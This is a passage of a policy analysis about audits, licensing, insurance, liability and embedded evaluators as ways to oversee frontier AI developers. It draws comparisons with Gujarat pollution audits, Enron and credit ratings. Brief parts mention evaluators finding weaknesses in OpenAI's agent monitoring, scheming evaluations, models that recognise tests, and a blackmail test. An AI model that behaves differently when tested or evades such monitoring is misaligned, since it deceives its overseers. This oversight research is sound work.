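Illinois was the first state to add that requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond the other two laws. The act takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says developers do not need a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. The auditor will judge whether the developer has substantially complied, examine its internal controls and recommend improvements. Cooley says the audit measures compliance with the act, while Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* says it measures compliance with the developer's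 own safety framework. The two largely overlap, because the act requires developers to follow their frameworks. The act applies even if only part of a developer's activity takes place in Illinois, so a large company would probably have to leave the state to avoid the audits.

California has started by regulating the auditors, without yet requiring anyone to hire them. Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, and it is now Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, although the Institute for Law & AI wrote that it had failed. The bill's liability shield did fail. SB 813 covers only designated IVOs, but its companion, AB 1405, sets basic rules for all AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the AI controls that state law requires without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not examine their own earlier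 work. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

Neither California law requires an auditor to tell the state what it finds. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company. The report must list deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate and disclose any gaps in the auditor's access. An IVO must also report to the state every year, but only on its methods, its funding and governance, and changes to its application. It could find a serious weakness at a developer and comply with both laws by telling only that developer.

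SB 813 also gives companies little reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the existence of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's summary suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour, but notes that the phrase is unclear. A bad audit might instead help the person suing. Cooley warns developers in Illinois that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets companies keep some communications with their lawyers confidential. Because audits under SB 813 are voluntary, a developer in California that expects a bad report can choose not to commission one.

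The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, moved the agency's deadline for publishing its criteria for IVOs from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and its deadline for opening the registry from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The order also called for advice on placing IVOs inside the laboratories and having them verify safety frameworks and kill switches, but it could not itself make audits compulsory.

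An AI law that Connecticut enacted in spring 2026 created a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. The Institute for Law & AI explains that certification by an IVO would help a company in court without protecting it completely from liability. This is close to the bargain that California's legislators removed from SB 813.

### The FRONTIER Act

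The most detailed plan, the FRONTIER Act, is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

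The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of audit. Large developers would hire an independent expert every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also need a federally licensed IVO to continually assess whether their frameworks and precautions were good enough. The IVO's work would cover models that a company uses only internally.

At least every six months, the IVO would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the IVO's recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps were adequate. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to issue another report within a week. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after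 a serious incident.

The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed the IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The draft also called for audits twice a year and a liability shield for IVOs, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. The bill keeps a shield, under which an injured person could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe only if its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Losing its licence would therefore be a greater risk for a careless IVO than being sued.

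The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. If Congress passed it in 2027, Illinois's audits might never begin. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a Republican like Obernolte, called federal preemption of state laws a "non-starter" when the draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

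The table compares the laws and the bill. The federal thresholds in its last two rows apply to totals over the previous three years.

| Law or bill | Who must have an audit | Who does it | Against what | Who sees the report | What can follow a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No auditor | No audit standard | No audit report; the public sees the developer's own documents | The attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties |
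| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | An independent expert the developer hires | The act, including the duty to follow the developer's own framework | The state emergency agency and attorney general; the public sees a redacted version | The attorney general can sue |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | An IVO that the state designates | Methods the IVO sets out in its application | No duty to send findings to the state | A court can consider the audit if someone sues |
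| California AB 1405 | Nobody | A registered auditor | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The audited company | No penalty for the company under this law |
| Connecticut pilot | Companies can seek certification | One of up to five approved IVOs | The IVO's certification standards | A court, if the company relies on its certificate | The company lacks the certificate's help in court |
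| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | An independent expert the developer hires | The developer's own framework | Federal officials and the public, in redacted form | Attorneys general can seek up to $1 million a day for breaches |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion (earlier draft: revenue above $500 million) | A federally licensed IVO (earlier draft: licensed by CAISI) | Whether precautions against catastrophe are adequate | The Commerce Department; the public sees a redacted version | The developer must respond; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

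### Who can stop a model

None of these auditors can stop a developer from training or releasing a model. An Illinois auditor who finds a serious violation can only describe it in a report, and the attorney general then decides whether to sue. In California, an auditor may have no one to report a violation to except the company.

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would come closest to having legal power to intervene. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully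 broke an order could face ten years in prison.

The Secretary alone would make the decision. The bill makes these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary who licenses the IVOs but could ignore the advice. If the Secretary did nothing, an IVO would have no right of appeal, even if it was certain of the danger.

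Most problems an auditor finds will not be imminent catastrophes, and developers would be under less pressure to fix them. The bill penalises a very large developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or does not respond to its report. It does not list failure to carry out a recommended correction as a violation, although the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is less than 1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which might matter more to a company that size.

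Supporters of licensed private auditors can defend leaving decisions about intervention to the government. An order to halt a product worth billions of dollars affects customers, workers and rivals, and voters can hold a government responsible for it in a way they cannot with a private firm. But licensed auditors then do not replace a public regulator, because the government still has to decide what to do with their findings and needs enough expertise to understand them. Supporters of licensed auditors and supporters of a public regulator disagree mainly about who should gather and interpret the evidence.

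### Audits of weak frameworks

If an audit checks only whether a developer kept the promises in its framework, a developer with a weak framework can pass. Suppose a company promises to run one set of hacking tests on every new model before release. The tests are too easy to reveal what the model can do, but the company always runs them, so the auditor correctly reports full compliance. A rival that promises ten difficult tests and completes nine gets a worse report. Companies that expect an audit therefore have a reason to promise less. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could also change its framework and would have 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification.

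Such audits can still catch a company that breaks even modest promises, or one that has published an impressive framework but has not put it into practice. They also give outsiders better grounds to believe that a published framework describes what the company does, which makes it easier to criticise what the framework leaves out.

Governments can reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements. Illinois lists subjects that every framework must cover, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and responses to incidents. The FRONTIER Act has a similar list and would also require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements and review them every year. A list of subjects alone does not ensure a good framework, since a company can satisfy it by setting a risk threshold too high for any model to reach.

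A stronger remedy is to have auditors judge the framework itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, as well as with its own policies. The FRONTIER Act's continuing assessments follow this approach, but only for the very largest developers. The other developers the bill covers would have only the yearly check against their own frameworks.

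Judging adequacy is also much harder than checking compliance. The FRONTIER Act treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no accident record for estimating the chance that a new model will help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, and forecasts of its benefits are also uncertain. An IVO that expected a model to speed up medical research could credit it with enormous benefits and accept a higher risk of catastrophe. Two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

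## The case for insurance, liability or voluntary checks instead

A licensed auditor that wrongly approves a model may lose nothing for years, because catastrophes are rare. The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays for the mistake with its own capital, so it has a reason to examine a developer carefully even though the developer is its customer. Others who do not want to rely on statutory overseers prefer voluntary checks. Some fear that officials with the power to halt AI development would slow useful work or punish companies they dislike. Some who want a worldwide halt doubt that any overseer can yet tell whether a frontier model is safe.

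### Making developers pay for harm

An insurer pays only what its customer owes, so compulsory insurance would do little if courts rarely held developers liable. According to an essay in Noema magazine, an AI developer under current US law generally owes damages only if it failed to take a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that the precaution would have prevented the harm. Few precautions are well established for frontier AI because it is so new, so a company could release a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers and owe the patients nothing. Trout (2024) proposes strict liability for AI disasters, which would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care, largely because they can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else.

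*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic about existing law. It argues that US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not just by what was common in the industry. A voluntary standard, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, could therefore count against a developer that ignored it, even if every rival did too.

Supporters of liability also like that it leaves technical decisions to the companies. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, argues that liability grows automatically with risk and that developers often know the cheapest way to reduce that risk. Developers and their customers could divide responsibility by contract, but they could not sign away the rights of a stranger whom the model harms, because the stranger has no contract with either of them.

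### How an insurance policy would constrain a developer

Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of harm, and the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of paying all of it. The expected payout is $10 million a year, and the premium would be somewhat higher to cover costs and profit. If better monitoring of the developer's AI agents halved the risk, the expected payout would fall to $5 million. The developer would save money by installing the monitoring if it cost under about $5 million a year, and no official would have to order it.

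The policy could also require the developer to report incidents promptly and let the insurer's engineers inspect its systems, and the insurer could cancel the policy if the developer broke these terms. The insurer could exclude certain losses, leaving the developer to bear them. It might exclude harm from any model that the developer had not tested for hacking ability, which would give the developer a strong reason to run the tests. If the law also forbade developers to operate without insurance, an insurer's refusal to sell a policy would stop a developer much as losing a licence would.

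Legislators would have to restrict what policies can exclude. Otherwise a developer could comply by buying a cheap policy that left out its most dangerous models. Legislators would also have to decide whether victims still get paid when the developer has broken a condition of the policy.

One insurer that covers many companies may invest in safety that none of them would pay for alone. LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it, but its owner gains nothing from their safety and so spends too little on fire resistance. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood saves money on every house that does not burn. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carried a proposal to make each AI firm share the cost of its rivals' catastrophes. The firms might then insure one another, as many of the largest US law firms do, and would have a reason to monitor their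 rivals and share safety research.

The main difficulty is that insurers know too little about AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards their customers claim to have exist, so they cannot tell careful customers from careless ones or notice when a customer takes more risks after buying cover. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not built a way to verify customers' security. They could charge for the risk but did little to reduce it. Some insurers want to avoid AI altogether. Tech Policy Press, citing the Financial Times, says AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

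To price frontier AI risk properly, an insurer would need the same access and expertise as an auditor. Mandatory insurance would therefore still need evaluators, but they would work for an insurer that loses money if they miss something, which is better than having AI companies pay their own auditors. This advantage is weakest for rare disasters, since an insurer that asks few questions and charges little could attract customers and collect premiums for years before it had to pay a claim.

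### Losses that no insurer could pay

Liability and insurance also stop working when the harm exceeds the money available to pay for it. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its models carry a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million because it cannot lose more than it owns. If it buys a policy that covers the first $1 billion, this risk adds about $1 million to the premium, or a thousandth of the expected harm.

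The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies did not want to build plants without protection against larger claims. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million of public money on top of the private insurance. The Act also capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the public money with contributions from the industry.

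The system now has two layers. The operator of a large plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the layers provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

US nuclear liability coverage has been enough so far. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the most serious at a US commercial reactor. But the Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Victims or taxpayers would bear most of the cost of a US accident of that size.

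Five AI developers could match the nuclear pool by promising about $3.2 billion each, which the largest could probably afford. That much money would easily cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but not most of the damage from a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. Such a pandemic might also kill the people entitled to compensation.

The nuclear system supports the idea that companies watch each other when they share losses. After Three Mile Island, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect its members' plants, and the industry's mutual property insurer covers only members. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every reactor and keeps its own inspectors at the plants, so Price-Anderson is evidence for insurance alongside a regulator and doesn't show that insurance alone would be enough.

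Trout proposes a compulsory AI Disaster Insurance Program for uninsurable losses. Developers above a set size would pay a fee for each training run, and independent experts would work with a government agency on risk modelling and safety research. A government can charge for harm that no private insurer could pay for, which would bring the price closer to the true expected cost. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. If the fee depended only on this, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for equally large runs. To charge the careless one more, the agency would have to judge each developer's precautions, as a supervisor does.

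Catastrophe bonds would draw on investors' money as well. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a scheme in which investors put up money that a separate company holds in safe assets, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the investors' money goes towards the losses and they don't get it back. Regulators could require such bonds as a condition of a licence. The market price would show the public how dangerous investors think a developer is, but investors, like insurers, can judge this only from the information they receive.

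### The White House Accord

Voluntary checks do not need a legislature or a willing insurer. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text, which commits each company to:

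1. controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems
2. an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and sees that the company acts on them

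The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step.

The board committee could be the most useful part because a board, unlike an outside auditor, can dismiss a chief executive or delay a product. But the directors also have a duty to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay.

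The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it does not set up a common auditor or a single way of testing. Each company can therefore decide who gets access and what they examine, so two companies can both claim to comply after very different checks.

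### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord requires. On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who have continuing access and work inside a developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need such access because testing a finished model shortly before release is too late to catch problems that arise during development.

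Anthropic and OpenAI then negotiated with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people who said both companies still wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

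Ten days later, Anthropic announced generous terms for METR. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

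Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. Its first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

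OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. The table shows what each evaluator examines at the two companies and the main limits on its work.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No customer data or legally privileged material, and normally no details of model architecture |
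| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Tests of what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Anthropic pays; access and reporting were still under discussion in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
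| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards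 exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi praises the choice of organisations but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

The agreements do protect the evaluators in some ways. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish a list of the access it requested and the requests OpenAI refused. It will also send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publish facts it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo verifies them independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. The public can therefore learn that information is missing, but not what that information is.

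OpenAI staff may still hesitate to talk. In October the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Little of the embedded teams' work is public yet, and Transluce doesn't start until early December. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but these continue a series it began before its staff moved in, so they are little evidence of what embedding adds. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

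Earlier voluntary reviews were not always favourable to the companies that permitted them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claims about the risks of automated AI research, and criticised the small sample and wording of the staff survey behind them. A month later, however, METR (2026) disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

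Defenders of voluntary checks can point out that they can start sooner than mandatory ones. METR staff were working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, while Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The best reply is that a company can also change the terms quickly. OpenAI offered much less in November than Altman had promised in September, and the evaluators had no legal means to demand the rest.

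### The fear that oversight does harm

The Trump administration argues that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), another executive order in June 2026 aimed to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation, with the government working "collaboratively" with companies on security.

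The June order gives the government 30 days to review the most capable models before release. A draft had proposed 90 days, which could use up much of the time in which a model leads the market, because developers release new models every few months. Trump put off signing that draft after objections from industry figures including David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, according to Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026). By late November the administration still favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

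Some critics believe regulation would mainly protect the largest companies. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that some AI executives want rules because they would keep out start-ups and freely available models. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suits it. Their argument has some merit for licensing and audits, which cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. But both men invest in technology companies that regulation could affect, and legislators have mostly exempted small developers, as Illinois did with its audit requirement.

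Andreessen also fears political misuse. He has accused US bank supervisors of pressing banks to drop cryptocurrency firms. Trump made a similar complaint, and in August 2025 he ordered bank regulators to stop using a customer's reputation to discourage banks from serving it. This matters for AI because Wills takes bank supervision as a model, and the wide discretion he wants could let officials hurt a company without proving it broke a rule.

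Legislators can limit that danger by defining when officials may halt a model, making orders expire and letting companies appeal to a court. The FRONTIER Act would also leave the decision to the Commerce Secretary rather than the president. These limits would do little if the courts were slow or the Secretary did what the president wanted.

Oversight does not necessarily slow AI adoption. CSIS warns that businesses may hold back from adopting AI if they cannot insure it, and insurers are pulling back from covering AI partly because they cannot verify customers' safeguards. Trustworthy outside checks could help insurers do that. Nobody has yet measured whether this benefit would outweigh the delays from the checks, because the laws requiring them are too new.

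### The doubt that anyone can verify safety

Some of the people most worried about AI expect little from inspectors. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international halt to advanced AI development. They argue that nobody knows how to make an AI far more capable than humans pursue the goals its makers intend. If they are right, a model could cause a disaster even after an auditor confirmed that its developer had followed every procedure.

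Evaluators admit that their methods are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said they become less accurate when researchers test several agents working together rather than a single model. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong or missed key details.

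A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test. Researchers try to detect this with "scheming" evaluations, which look for signs that a model is secretly working against its developers. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many of these evaluations for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's researchers kept closing off a model's other options until it tried blackmail. Sacks took the institute's criticism as evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. People who want a halt can instead conclude that tests this poor cannot prove a model is safe either.

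The best reply is that an overseer can be useful without being able to certify a model as safe. The testers who found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring did not need to know everything the company's agents might do. An overseer can also check whether a developer protects its models from theft or hides incidents without knowing how to certify that those models are safe.

A treaty to halt the training of more powerful models would need inspectors too, because each country would want to know that the others were complying. The inspectors would have to track AI chips and inspect data centres. This is probably easier than judging a model's intentions, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A national regulator could be equally cautious and refuse to license a model until its developer produced convincing evidence that it was safe. If no such evidence could exist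 yet, the licence requirement would amount to a halt.

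## Do auditors paid by the company report what they find?

An auditor that reports a serious flaw may lose the client. Suppose a developer's business is worth $15 million to an audit firm over three years. The firm finds a flaw and thinks an adverse report carries a 30% chance of losing the client, so an honest report has an expected cost of $4.5 million. If the firm softens its report and someone later exposes this, lawsuits and lost customers would cost it $50 million. Softening the report is therefore more profitable in expectation unless the chance of exposure is above 9%, because 9% of $50 million is $4.5 million.

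Few auditors would calculate this so coldly, and many would report the flaw anyway. But the example shows two ways a regulator can make honesty cost the auditor less than leniency. The first is to reduce the auditor's dependence on the client. If the state assigned auditors and the chance of losing the work fell to 5%, honesty would cost an expected $750,000, and a 1.5% chance of exposure would be enough to keep the firm honest. The second is to raise the chance of exposure. If someone repeated one audit in five and always caught a softened report, leniency would cost an expected $10 million, more than twice what it saves.

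### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to try both remedies at once (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's high court had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements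 they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
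3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Auditors reported levels of particles in the air above the limit at 7% of plants, while the colleges found them above it at 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously low.

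Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. Some firms audited plants under both systems and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement is not explained by more honest firms taking over the work. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there.

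The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The average depends partly on a few extreme plants, and the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

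Duflo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the regulator punished plants. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. Honest reports changed the conduct of the plants most likely to face these penalties. An accurate audit of an AI developer might likewise change little if nobody would punish what it revealed.

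The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all four and there were too few plants to test each one separately. The changes also depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee but no re-checks could simply keep the extra money. If auditors were re-checked but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after the colleges had re-checked one of their clients, which suggests that the re-checks helped too. The researchers did not assign either of these at random, so other causes are possible.

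The Gujarat result may not fully apply to AI. A second team that measures the pollution in a factory's waste water can expect a similar answer to the first, but one that retests an AI model may get a different answer because the developer has updated it or because the model responds differently to slightly different instructions. Gujarat also had at least 34 audit firms doing much the same job. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world, and one that tests for biological weapons cannot replace one that studies deception. An auditor who needs months to understand a company should probably also stay longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits.

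They estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### Enron, credit ratings, breast implants and the 737 MAX

Gujarat's auditors were small firms with little reputation to protect, but Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. It earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, because its accounting worried them. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When Enron complained about Carl Bass, an expert at Andersen who had objected to its accounting, Andersen removed him from work on Enron. Enron went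 bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

Andersen's choice looks foolish for the firm as a whole. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, and the partners there had far more to lose from an honest report than the firm did. The penalties for being caught had also been small until then. In June 2001, Andersen paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. The interests of an AI audit firm and the people who sign its reports could diverge in the same way, particularly if the firm also sells the developer other services.

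Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into bonds paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and a bank could show a bond to several agencies and hire the most generous. Caroline Siegel-Singh, who wants companies and governments to pool money for AI evaluators, draws the parallel with AI auditing in the Jefferson Public Radio article. A US Senate investigation later found that the agencies had downgraded to junk more than 90% of the subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 that they had once rated AAA, their top rating.

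Some of these ratings were honest mistakes, since the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the payments mattered too. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and that the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

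In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate such securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act ordered a study instead, and the SEC never introduced the system. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings in 2015, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. Both settlements came about a decade after the agencies had collected their fees for the ratings.

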